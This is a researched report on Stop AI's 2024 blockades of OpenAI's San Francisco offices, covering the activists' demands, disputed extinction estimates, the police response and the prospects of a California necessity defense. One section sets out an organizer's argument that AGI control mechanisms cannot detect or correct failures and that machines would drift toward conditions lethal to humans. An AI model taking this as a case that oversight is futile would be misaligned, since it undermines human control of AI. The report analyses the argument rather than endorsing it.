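# Stop AI's October 2024 blockade of OpenAI's San Francisco office

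## Who were Stop AI, and what did they want from OpenAI?

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that campaigns for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 and committed it to nonviolent civil disobedience. On 21 October 2024 the group set out to block the gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street, San Francisco, by sitting in front of it. Its organizers expected arrest and hoped to argue their case before a jury.

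OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. It began as a non-profit, and *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stop AI (2025) quoted this definition back at the company in a July press release.

That definition is economic, and others differ. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes AGI as AI that equals people at most cognitive tasks, and uses "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses them. In an undated proposal, Stop AI defines AGI as AI that is more intelligent than any one person in every domain, and expects it to quickly become superintelligence. Much of the group's case depends on that expectation, because AI that only matched people at most office work would threaten jobs long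 before it threatened the species.

### The break with PauseAI

Both of Stop AI's founders came out of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns lawfully to halt the most advanced AI development. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He took the idea from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technology risks. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, leads the movement's separate American organization, PauseAI US.

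Kirchner was meanwhile running protests and social media accounts under the name No AGI. On 12 February 2024 he and Elmore held a demonstration outside OpenAI, which had just dropped a ban on military uses from its usage policy. Dozens of people came. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reports that Elmore asked for an indefinite global pause until AGI could be made safe, while Kirchner thought nobody should build it at all and preferred research on emulating the human brain. Kirchner told the reporter he worried that people would lose their work and, with it, much of the meaning in their lives. He hardly mentioned the extinction argument, which dominated the group's material by October.

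They eventually split over tactics. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," because Kirchner and Reichstadter had pushed for civil disobedience that would break the law. PauseAI US had given a similar reason in a November 2025 statement that appears alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, saying its leaders would not let the two take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Reichstadter's account, as Morgan relates it, includes no expulsion. He met Kirchner through PauseAI, they found that they both believed in civil resistance, and they started their own group because PauseAI ruled that out.

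The accounts agree on the cause of the split but differ on which side ended the relationship. The refusal is better attested, because it appears in the written statement, which does not mention throwing anyone out. Elmore gave her blunter version in April 2026, days after a man attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She was being asked about her movement's links to violence at the time and had good reason to stress the distance between the groups. Kirchner said the groups also differed in their aims. In a 2024 Stop AI release quoted by WIRED, he said that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that the same was true of stopping AGI altogether.

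Reichstadter had worked as a jeweler for 20 years and held a degree in physics and mathematics, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. He also had long experience of protest. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Kirchner, nearly two decades younger, had previously been involved with No AGI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces Stop AI back to that name, which began as an informal hashtag. Stop AI's July 2025 release lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen. Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, and neither he nor Reichstadter still belongs to the group.

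### The demands of October 2024

Stop AI issued a press release a week before the blockade. On 14 October, Remmelt Ellen (2024) reprinted passages from it, with his comments between them, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. Ellen was one of the group's organizers and coordinates projects on stopping or pausing AI at a program called AI Safety Camp. He did not agree with everything in the release, which a colleague had written, so the post records a disagreement within the group as well as its plan.

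The demand in those passages is that nobody build AGI unless someone can prove it would stay safe indefinitely. The release also claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking the entrances of AI offices and data centers. Ellen, by contrast, wrote that a handful of people at a gate could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labor, uses and hardware it depends on. He still wanted to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped causing "increasing harms".

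Ellen believed those harms were already happening. He accused OpenAI of laundering people's texts and images into its models, using enormous amounts of energy, and generating disinformation and deepfakes. In the comments, he added creative workers losing jobs to shoddy replacements, the poor treatment of workers OpenAI had paid, and plagiarism in schools. He also accused OpenAI of illegally converting from a non-profit into a company. A companion post, *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions*, described this as a betrayal, saying that OpenAI had recruited researchers on a promise of safety and then pushed the safety researchers out. OpenAI's restructuring was legally controversial because the operating agreement then in force put the charitable mission ahead of profit, but Ellen cited no ruling that the change was unlawful. The organizers also meant to rely on the present harms in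 court.

The longer list of policies now associated with Stop AI came later, or at least cannot be dated to October. The surviving version of the group's proposal mentions o3, which OpenAI revealed in December 2024. In it, Stop AI calls on governments to destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies that make them, track computer hardware like nuclear supplies, and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video outright. Stop AI also proposes a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported calls at a February 2025 protest for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower. He died in November 2024, so this cannot have been among the October demands. By May 2025, Kirchner was calling for a ban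 on superintelligence as well as AGI, in an interview for *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (Campbell, 2025).

### The polls

In its October release, Stop AI cited a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and accused OpenAI and the US government of disregarding the will of the people. Ellen gave the poll less weight, noting that it takes no effort to tick an answer to a question framed in a certain way. He expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue. Because the poll asked what regulators should do, it doesn't show how many of the 63% would have supported a blockade.

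The release claimed that AI experts put the chance of AGI causing human extinction at 14–30%. Ellen objected to this range, though it came from his own side, because its two ends were from separate surveys and the upper one was from a smaller sample that probably attracted people who were already worried. A reader, Oscar Sykes, pointed out that the median answer in the larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, was 5%. The 14% was a mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull far above the median. Ellen conceded the mistake and corrected his note. The question behind the figure also covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

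He and his colleague had also disagreed about which way the experts were likely to be wrong. The colleague thought researchers understated the danger because they did not want to believe their profession would end the world. Ellen answered that they could just as easily be overstating it, after decades in a field that kept announcing that powerful AI was imminent. He concluded that asking people for probabilities was a poor way to find out anything and that the reasoning was what mattered.

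### From "cannot be proved safe" to 99%

The release's own estimate of the probability that AGI would cause extinction was more than 99%, far above any survey's. The reason given was that no experiment or mathematical proof could rule out an AGI eventually wanting something fatal to humans. Ellen called this "a reasoning leap" and tried to fill in the missing steps.

In his version, nobody can prove in advance that AGI is safe, either by experiment, because there is no AGI to test, or by mathematics, because nobody can build a sound model of how a machine that keeps modifying itself will affect the wider world over time. Engineers know that complex systems eventually break down in ways their designers did not foresee. If an AGI had taken over people's jobs and begun to manage their surroundings, he argued, its failures would build up toward lethality "at some unknown rate", and given enough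 time the risk would pass 99%. He held that control mechanisms cannot prevent this because there are fundamental limits to what they can detect and correct.

In the last step, Ellen argued that machinery as a whole would, over time, push the environment toward conditions that suit it and not us. Silicon hardware is made and maintained under temperatures and chemical conditions that would kill people. Components and code vary as they are copied, and the variants that persist and get reproduced become more common, much as in natural selection. Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence. Unlike the press release's argument, it does not depend on the AGI's goals.

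The opening steps, even if true, don't establish how likely disaster is. Nobody can prove that a new drug will never harm anyone, but that doesn't make the drug deadly. Getting from a missing proof to near-certain death requires a rate of fatal failure that stays up. If the chance of a fatal failure is *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero. At 1% a year, the total risk passes 99% after about 460 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the danger falls as people and machines learn from mistakes, and Ellen leaves that open by calling the rate "unknown".

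Readers pressed Ellen on this point. One observed that semiconductor factories are highly automated and full of failures, yet these failures do not build up and kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that such factories depend on living workers and the human economy around them, so a factory that killed too many people would stop running. He argued that an AGI able to maintain itself without humans would not have that restraint. This is a serious answer, but it also makes the large assumption that people will hand over the entire industrial base and be unable to take it back.

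Vasco Grilo, another commenter, doubted that they would, because he assumed people would select AI systems that benefited them. Ellen thought corporations were increasingly making that choice for everyone, and could sell harmful products by hiding the damage, as tobacco and oil companies had done. Their main disagreement is probably about who does the selecting, which is a question about politics and markets that no theorem about the limits of control can settle.

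The press release warned that, according to some experts, AGI could arrive that year, but Ellen wrote that this made no sense to him. When Grilo put the chance of human extinction within ten years at less than one in a million, Ellen replied, two days before the blockade, that he agreed as far as AI was concerned. Readers of the press release could not have known that his 99% was a claim about the long run.

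Ellen also made a more modest, precautionary argument that withstands these objections. It holds that developers should not build the technology if they cannot show that its long-term risk is below some very small threshold. This doesn't require an estimate of 99%, but it does require a view about who carries the burden of proof and how much benefit humanity should give up to avoid a risk it cannot measure.

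### How the forum received it

Forum users voted the post down to minus 13, while a comment from a user called titotal, who told Ellen that the release was badly written and would hurt his cause, reached plus 121. Titotal argued that readers would notice only the 99% claim, which was in bold and highlighted in red. They would then look up what experts thought, find that only a fringe believed such a number, and dismiss the group as cranks. Titotal added that the exclamation marks and capital letters made it worse. Another reader warned that even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from the claim that extinction was all but certain.

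Ellen said he broadly agreed with titotal about the text and would use the advice, though he still defended the reasoning behind the figure. When a commenter worried that a blockade would invite ridicule while the public saw no immediate danger, he suggested putting more emphasis on the harm OpenAI was already doing to ordinary people. A user called ClimateDoc doubted that the tone would matter much, arguing that the public probably did not check activists' claims against expert opinion and that climate groups had grown while making claims stronger than the science supported. Nick Laing shared titotal's objections but voted for the post anyway because he admired people willing to stand up to OpenAI, though he did not expect the blockade to do much to stop AGI.

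By July 2025, Stop AI's press release no longer included the 99% figure. The group instead cited a 19% estimate from the AI Impacts survey and based its demand on the argument that the companies building the technology bore the burden of proof.

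## What happened on 21 October 2024, and was it the first blockade?

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter very probably blocked OpenAI's entrance at 575 Florida Street on 21 October 2024, because by early January they were due to stand trial for it. Much less is known about how long they stayed, how many people joined them and what the police did. It was not their first blockade. According to Stop AI, they had blocked the same entrance four weeks earlier, and a road outside another OpenAI building twelve days before that.

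### Evidence that the sit-in went ahead

Stop AI announced the sit-in for noon on a Monday. In his forum post, Remmelt Ellen stressed that it would be peaceful and that the group refused to work with any activist who had other plans. In its press release, the group predicted that police would arrest the protesters, who once freed would return to the gate and keep blocking it until a court jailed them to await trial. The release uses "we" throughout, but Ellen named only Kirchner and Reichstadter as willing to go through repeated arrests. According to Techdirt, Reichstadter promoted the blockade on Twitter by claiming that OpenAI's people "want to see you dead".

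The best evidence that they carried out the plan is a notice Stop AI posted on the events site Luma ahead of a trial date of 6 January 2025. It invited supporters to the courthouse at 850 Bryant Street, where Kirchner and Reichstadter were to go on trial for blocking the Florida Street entrance on 21 October and for two actions in September. Stop AI was on the defendants' side and had reason to advertise a blockade. But the notice gave a time and a courtroom that anyone could check, and the group would be unlikely to invite the public to a trial over something that never happened.

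KQED (2025), a San Francisco public broadcaster, provides some outside confirmation. It reported that Stop AI members were already facing charges from 2024 protests when they demonstrated at OpenAI the following February, but it did not date the earlier protests. Techdirt gives the same three dates as the trial notice, but its article also draws on Stop AI's Luma pages, so it probably repeats the group's own list.

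No police statement, court filing or news report about the day appears to be available online, so it's impossible to say when the sit-in ended or whether it kept anyone out of the building. Staff would normally have been coming and going at noon on a Monday, so the protesters could well have inconvenienced some of them. They may have held up other people too, since Ellen described the building as an office that OpenAI "co-rents".

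Nothing suggests that the sit-in turned violent, and no source reports injuries or damage on any of the three dates. KQED describes the defendants' charges as misdemeanors, lesser crimes that usually carry at most a year in county jail. But that September, Techdirt reports, co-founder Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head".

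OpenAI does not seem to have commented publicly on the October sit-in. More than a year later, the company did not respond when KQED asked for comment on the group's protests.

The protesters talked about their activities at length, but two of the main recordings are no longer on the platforms that carried them. The podcast *For Humanity* released an interview with Kirchner on 14 October, the same day as Ellen's post. On 5 December, six weeks after the blockade, it released *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 90-minute documentary made with the group that may well include footage of the blockade. The documentary had about 60,000 views before it was removed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, kept copies of both recordings, but her article quotes nothing from either about what happened at the gate. Ellen, Kirchner and Reichstadter also discussed their tactics in *Should we be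 engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, but the published notes do not describe any particular protest.

### Police and arrests

In the comments under his announcement, Ellen gave the only insider's description of how police were treating the group. A reader who had once clerked for an appellate court predicted "catch and release", reasoning that letting isolated, nonviolent protesters go is usually easier than taking them to trial. Ellen replied that this was already happening, but that he would be very surprised if it continued as the group repeated its barricades and more people joined. He added that the barricades would be easier to keep up if the worst outcome was a night in jail. He expected police to move the protesters around and said they would leave when the time came.

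Those remarks fit the September actions, but it is unclear whether they also cover 21 October. Ellen was probably not at the gate, because he wrote about "our organisers in the US" as though he were somewhere else, and Kirchner had to correct him about the site.

The trial notice doesn't show whether police arrested anyone that day. In California, officers generally release people accused of a misdemeanor with a citation, a written promise to appear in court, and prosecutors can file charges afterwards. Kirchner and Reichstadter could therefore have faced trial without spending a night in jail. If a court did hold them before trial, they were out by 22 February 2025, when both were outside OpenAI again.

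There is also no evidence that they kept returning to Florida Street as they had promised in the release. The trial notice lists no blockade after 21 October, so either they did not go back or any later blockade had not led to charges by January. Stop AI told supporters that it planned only to hold signs at a protest on 10 January, four days after the trial date, and would not block a road or building entrance.

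Some accounts of Stop AI mention "several" arrests, but none of them gives a figure for 21 October. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) says that police have arrested several members since 2024, counting all of the group's protests. Its later article, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, also uses "several" for arrests across blockades of AI offices and other protests. KQED says police detained several people in February 2025, and Transformer and KTVU both report three arrests that day.

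The trial notice names only Kirchner and Reichstadter as defendants for the three actions in 2024. There could have been more than two arrests, since police may have detained or cited other people whom prosecutors never charged. The notice suggests that both men took part on all three dates but doesn't state it explicitly.

### Was the gate on a public sidewalk?

Ellen believed that protesters sitting in front of the gate on Florida Street would not be trespassing, because his impression was that it opened directly onto the public sidewalk. At data centers, he expected that protesters would often be on private land and that security guards would be ready to act.

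He was answering the former law clerk, who had warned that a small group would find it hard to blockade a company's headquarters without trespassing, and that many jurisdictions let a property owner use reasonable force to remove a trespasser. If Ellen was right about the sidewalk, OpenAI could not lawfully have used such force against people sitting there, and prosecutors would have had trouble proving trespass, which depends on whose land a person is on.

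The property line might not run along the gate. If the gate stood slightly back from the sidewalk, someone sitting against it could have been on private land without realizing it. At the February 2025 protest, which took place at another building, officers told protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved "a few feet to the public sidewalk", according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). No available source shows where the line runs at 575 Florida Street, or exactly where Kirchner and Reichstadter sat.

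Sitting on public ground would not have made the blockade legal, because Section 647c of California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to willfully and maliciously obstruct someone's free movement on a street or sidewalk. Prosecutors would probably have needed a similar charge for the 12 September action anyway, because the protesters were blocking a road. KQED mentions "trespassing and other charges" across all the group's protests at OpenAI but doesn't say which charges came from which date. The original criminal complaint would presumably show whether prosecutors treated the Florida Street gate as private property.

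### The September blockades

The trial notice gives these details of the three actions in 2024:

| Date | Place | What the protesters blocked | Defendants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 1515 3rd Street | Road in front of OpenAI | Kirchner and Reichstadter | Stop AI's trial notice |
| 24 September | 575 Florida Street | Entrance to OpenAI | Kirchner and Reichstadter | Stop AI's trial notice |
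| 21 October | 575 Florida Street | Entrance to OpenAI | Kirchner and Reichstadter | Stop AI's trial notice |

On this evidence, the October sit-in was the group's third blockade, or its second if only blockades of entrances count. Even less is known about the September actions than about the October one, for which there is at least a published plan. Techdirt links the slogan "criminal record doesn't matter if we're all dead" to the 24 September action, which suggests that the protesters already expected to face charges. Ellen's comment that "catch and release" was already happening also suggests earlier encounters with the police, if he wrote it before 21 October.

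Reichstadter later gave a different starting point, October. In KQED's December 2025 report, he said that "the actions that we took from October to February", nonviolently blocking OpenAI's doors, had drawn attention around the world. The 12 September blockade doesn't fit that description because it blocked a road, but the 24 September blockade does, as it was at the same entrance as October's.

The trial notice is more reliable on the dates. Stop AI wrote it within about eleven weeks of the October blockade and listed each action separately, whereas Reichstadter was speaking about a year later and making a point about publicity. He may have misremembered, or he may have been thinking only of the blockades he believed people had noticed. The public argument over the October blockade could have made it stand out to him. Or prosecutors may have dropped the September charges by the time he spoke,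 though no source reports this.

### Confusion with February 2025

Some later reports make the 2024 blockades harder to trace by misdating the better-known protest of 22 February 2025, when Stop AI members chained OpenAI's front doors shut. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a November 2025 report for the radio station KALW, Levy (2025) says that three members chained themselves to the doors "last year" to stop employees from going to work. That would be 2024, but a press release from the San Francisco District Attorney dates the chaining to February 2025. According to the release, the protesters put the chain on the door and sat in front of it, so they did not chain themselves to it as Levy reports.

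Levy may have combined two events into one. The February protest took place on a Saturday, when KQED says the offices were closed, so few if any employees would have been there to stop. The stated aim of keeping people from work fits the three blockades of 2024 better, since they all fell on weekdays. There is no evidence that anyone used chains at Florida Street, where the group had announced only a sit-in.

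The locations are also easy to mix up. The 12 September action was in the road outside 1515 3rd Street, and Stop AI gave the address for the February protest as 1455 3rd Street. Both are in a different neighborhood from Florida Street. Gazetteer SF says that Wynd Kaufmyn, a member who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco, blocked "the gates" of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, which could be confused with the gate at Florida Street that Stop AI had planned to block in October 2024.

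Other reports leave out 2024. In November 2025, WIRED described the group's history and mentioned only the February arrests, and UnHerd traced Reichstadter's pending charges to the February protests alone. In a notice for a press conference that November, Stop AI said three members were facing charges for "repeatedly blockading the doors of OpenAI".

Techdirt mistakenly reported that Kirchner and Reichstadter "went on trial" on 6 January 2025, after the October blockade. Stop AI had warned in a notice that the court would most likely postpone the case until later that month. The January trial evidently never took place, because Gazetteer SF reported in 2026 that Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco.

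## Why did the group want to be arrested and tried?

Stop AI wanted a trial because it hoped a jury would find its blockades justified. In a release before the October sit-in, the group said its members would keep blockading, getting arrested and returning until a court held them in jail to await trial. They would then plead necessity, a defense that excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The group suggested that if they won, they might be able to block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content".

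The organizers also expected the sit-ins to disrupt OpenAI and attract attention before any verdict. Repeated arrests would show how seriously Kirchner and Reichstadter took the danger, and Ellen hoped this would signal to worried members of the public that they could act against AI companies too. At trial, the group could then present its evidence to a jury. But if Kirchner and Reichstadter, the only two people Ellen named, had been held in custody before trial, the blockades could have continued only if others joined.

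Most of the plan had precedents. Stop AI has drawn on *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), political scientist Gene Sharp's catalogue of protest tactics, which includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". The October plan combined all three. For its legal defense, the group looked to climate activists, who had used the necessity defense after their own arrests with what Ellen called "mixed results".

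### What a defendant must prove

California has no statute setting out a general necessity defense. Appellate courts developed it, and the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) gives the standard wording that judges read to jurors. The council last revised that wording in 2018, so it applied in October 2024. Defendants must prove that:

1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
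2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
4. they actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would have believed so too;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendants have to show that each of the six points is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge has to put the defense to the jury only if there is enough evidence for reasonable jurors to accept it, and can refuse if the evidence on any one point is too weak.

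Judges can also refuse to allow a necessity defense on grounds of public policy. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the California Court of Appeal held that demonstrators at an abortion clinic could not plead necessity, because the defense does not cover interference with other people's constitutional rights. That rule probably wouldn't have barred Stop AI from using the defense, since OpenAI's work was legal but had no comparable constitutional protection.

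### Two protest cases

The closest older precedent is *People v. Weber* (1984), decided by the appellate department of San Diego's superior court. Anti-nuclear protesters had trespassed and obstructed a street or sidewalk at a General Dynamics site and a Navy submarine base. One trial judge refused to let the jury consider a necessity defense and another allowed it, but both juries convicted. Sentences ranged from 12 days to almost six months in jail.

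On appeal, the court held that neither jury should have heard the necessity defense. It wrote that necessity "is not a cause or a potentiality" and requires an immediate, imminent fear. Otherwise, the court reasoned, hungry people could loot markets and people in pain could raid hospitals for drugs. It acknowledged that some people saw nuclear war as a matter of survival, but said hunger and pain were matters of survival too.

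In a more recent case, Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, stood trial in Sonoma County in 2023 over mass protests at an egg farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019. The group's members enter farms without permission to film conditions and take away sick animals. Judge Laura Passaglia did not let the jury consider necessity. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), a transcript of her ruling, gives several reasons.

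Passaglia held that the defense covers harm to people, not animals. Hsiung's side also cited the risk of salmonella, but she found no sign that the activists had acted to stop an outbreak. They had spoken of "exposing the farm's practices", which she took as an attempt to draw attention and bring about some later sanction. She saw "some inherent conflict" between an immediate danger and an event organized to combat it. "We are not doing a trial on policy," she told Hsiung's side, and she barred it from using evidence at trial to try to change her mind.

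The jury convicted Hsiung on three counts, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence, according to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026). In April 2026, the California Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on necessity in *People v. Hsiung* (2026). The judges were willing to assume that the defense might cover animals in some other case, but found no emergency in this one. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian, trained their members and timed both protests around an animal rights conference.

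The court nevertheless reversed two of the convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Those crimes require specific intent, so the jury should have heard evidence that Hsiung honestly, if wrongly, believed necessity made his actions lawful. The state attorney general's office protested that "a belief in necessity is now a defense," in a passage Roemer quotes. The Supreme Court of California left the opinion in place, according to its *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the reversed charges in August, according to the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026), a release from Hsiung's side.

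This second route to a jury is narrow. The belief has to be in good faith, and the route does not help someone accused only of refusing to leave private property, which was the conviction the court upheld. Hsiung had obtained written opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor. But Simpson warned farm owners in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that an opinion written to reach a desired result would probably undermine a claim of good faith. There is no sign that Stop AI had obtained a written opinion from a legal expert before October 2024, and Ellen told forum readers that he was not a lawyer.

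### Would the defense have covered a sit-in at OpenAI's gate?

The defendants would have had the most trouble proving that there was an emergency, that they had no legal alternatives, and that sitting at the gate would help prevent the harm.

The organizers described the emergency in two ways. In its notice for the January 2025 trial, Stop AI wrote that its actions were "justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". In October, Ellen had said that Kirchner and others would testify about imminent harms as well as extinction, and that the defense rested on the damage OpenAI was already doing. Including these harms was sensible, because extinction is grave enough for any court but hard to present as imminent, especially when Ellen himself did not expect AGI within a year.

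Present harms such as deepfakes and lost work were certainly happening, but California courts have repeatedly asked for a threat of physical harm. The defendants' best answer would have been the instruction's broader phrase, "bodily harm or evil", together with *In re Eichorn* (1998), in which the Court of Appeal held that a homeless man cited for sleeping in a park was entitled to a necessity instruction, since lack of sleep was arguably a significant evil and he could not afford to sleep elsewhere. His homelessness was a lasting condition rather than a sudden crisis. But sleeping in the park met his need that night, whereas blocking a gate would not have removed any deepfakes.

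Stop AI had also announced the time and place of the blockade a week in advance, which made it harder to claim that it was responding to an emergency. Christopher Berry, a Nonhuman Rights Project lawyer who supported Hsiung, answered this objection by telling Roemer that ongoing cruelty is still an emergency when every lawful avenue has failed and the authorities refuse to act. Stop AI could have made the same argument about AI development. But the Court of Appeal relied on a dictionary definition of an emergency as something "unforeseen", which does not easily fit a danger the group had been warning about for months.

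**Legal alternatives.** In the California Court of Appeal's *In re Weller* (1985), protesters who trespassed at a nuclear missile plant lost on this point because they could not show they had lacked an adequate alternative to trespassing. Stop AI's founders had an obvious alternative in lawful protest, which was the practice of the movement they came from. Kirchner had helped lead a legal demonstration outside OpenAI that February.

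Their best reply would have been that such methods had failed. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), where a prisoner had escaped to avoid a sexual attack, the court accepted that a history of futile complaints could excuse the failure to make another. Hsiung, who had contacted the authorities dozens of times, tried a similar argument, but the California Court of Appeal pointed out that he had never filed the sworn complaint that state law provides for suspected animal cruelty. There was no obvious equivalent for AGI, so Stop AI could at least have argued that it had not skipped a remedy designed for its problem. A judge would probably still have replied that protest, lobbying and elections remained available, however slow they seemed.

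**Proportionate harm** would have been much easier to show, because a peaceful sit-in creates little danger, certainly less than the catastrophe the group feared. The defendants also had not contributed to the emergency, since they had not helped to build AGI.

Willingness to go to jail is good evidence of sincerity. But the defendants also had to reasonably believe that the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm, and Ellen's candid view that many communities would have to act together would have hurt them on this point. The release's boast that a small group could easily stop AGI was closer to what the law requires, although a reasonable person would have found it harder to believe.

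Surveys of AI researchers could have helped show that fear of extinction was reasonable, but not that sitting outside one of OpenAI's buildings would prevent extinction, since the company had other offices and staff could presumably work elsewhere. The most promising answer is that repeated blockades by growing crowds would slow the work and give governments time to act. But this depends on what other people do later, and Passaglia refused to treat a similar indirect effect as prevention in Hsiung's case.

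A judge could have kept the defense from the jury if the evidence on any one of these points was weak, and the precedents available in October 2024 made that outcome likely.

### The objections in October 2024

The former appellate law clerk who commented on Ellen's post questioned whether even a victory would achieve what the group wanted. If "catch and release" continued, the group might not get a trial, though Ellen did not expect it to last.

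The clerk also explained that an acquittal generally does not bind later courts. Ellen replied that he had personally doubted the group could win "a free pass every time", and asked whether the group could take the case higher only by losing. The answer was essentially yes, because defendants generally cannot appeal a judgment in their favor and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. The group would therefore have needed to lose at trial for a chance to set a binding precedent. Even an appeal might not set one, because some appellate courts designate about 90% of their decisions as non-precedential.

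An acquittal can still influence later cases. The clerk noted that another judge might find the reasoning persuasive, or a prosecutor might decide not to bring a similar case. Prosecutors can also change which charges they bring. Juries in Utah and in Merced, California, had acquitted Direct Action Everywhere activists of theft or burglary after the defense argued that sick animals had no commercial value. The Intercept reported that prosecutors dropped the theft and burglary charges against Hsiung a week before his trial and went ahead with trespass and conspiracy. An organizer from his group suspected that the prosecutors had learned from the earlier acquittals.

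An acquittal also would not have stopped police or OpenAI from removing protesters, because a successful necessity defense excuses what someone has already done but gives them no right to do it again. Ellen accepted removal as part of protesting, but it undercuts the hope expressed in the release of blocking entrances indefinitely.

Ellen had not considered the clerk's last warning, that OpenAI could sue the protesters for damages. He wasn't sure whether a lawsuit would be a serious personal risk to the American organizers or a great opportunity to make their case against the company in public. He added that Kirchner had no money to hand over anyway.

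### Why go to trial expecting to lose?

Some activists see a trial as worthwhile even if it ends in conviction. Before her 2026 trial over the February 2025 protest, Wynd Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out." She faced up to a year in jail, though she expected about 30 days, and the jury convicted her.

Judges have long told protesters to expect punishment. In *Weller*, Justice Clinton White wrote that people who defy valid laws "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions" and hope that historians judge them kindly. Stop AI's plan to seek arrest fits that view better than it fits the necessity defense, in which defendants argue that they deserve no punishment.

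How much of the group's message jurors hear depends heavily on the judge. Kaufmyn thought her trial might take ten days if the jury could consider necessity, and less if it couldn't. A defendant who loses that defense may also be unable to show the jury related evidence. In Hsiung's trial, The Intercept reported, Passaglia kept almost all the photographs and video of animal cruelty from the jury. After a similar ruling in San Francisco, jurors might have heard very little about AI.

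A conviction allows a defendant to appeal. Justin Marceau, a law professor who later led Hsiung's appeal, called the 2023 verdict "less a setback than an opportunity" to argue about the legal status of animals before higher courts and the public. Hsiung did not win that argument, but his appeal gave later defendants a better chance of telling a jury why they believed their actions were lawful. He had expert lawyers, support from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Climate Defense Project, and nearly three years to pursue the case.

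## What became of the charges?

No source reports an outcome for the charges over the October 2024 blockade. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Stop AI member Wynd Kaufmyn over a protest at a different OpenAI building on 22 February 2025. She was the first member to stand trial in the city, according to Gazetteer SF, so Kirchner and Reichstadter had not yet had the jury trial they wanted.

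The two men were due to stand trial on 6 January 2025 for the three blockades of 2024, but neither Stop AI nor any news outlet seems to have reported what happened in court.

### The chained doors, February 2025

The February protest, which a KQED reporter attended, took place at OpenAI's headquarters on 3rd Street, near the Chase Center arena. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the company's doors, and invited anyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join in. Reichstadter told the crowd, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action". He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door and sat down in front of it with others.

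Reichstadter had therefore stated his legal defense before the blockade. This would have helped him prove that he actually believed the blockade was necessary, one of the defense's requirements. He would still have had the harder task of showing that chaining the doors of a closed office on a Saturday could prevent anything.

According to the San Francisco District Attorney, OpenAI called 911 and asked to have the protesters removed. When the protesters refused to move to the public sidewalk, officers cited them and cut the chain off the door. KQED says those detained included Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Officers probably released them with citations, as Remmelt Ellen had said police were already doing in October.

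### Three defendants and a subpoena

By November 2025, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were awaiting a joint trial. KQED reported that all three readily admitted stopping OpenAI from doing business, and that they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said in a statement that the trial would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI.

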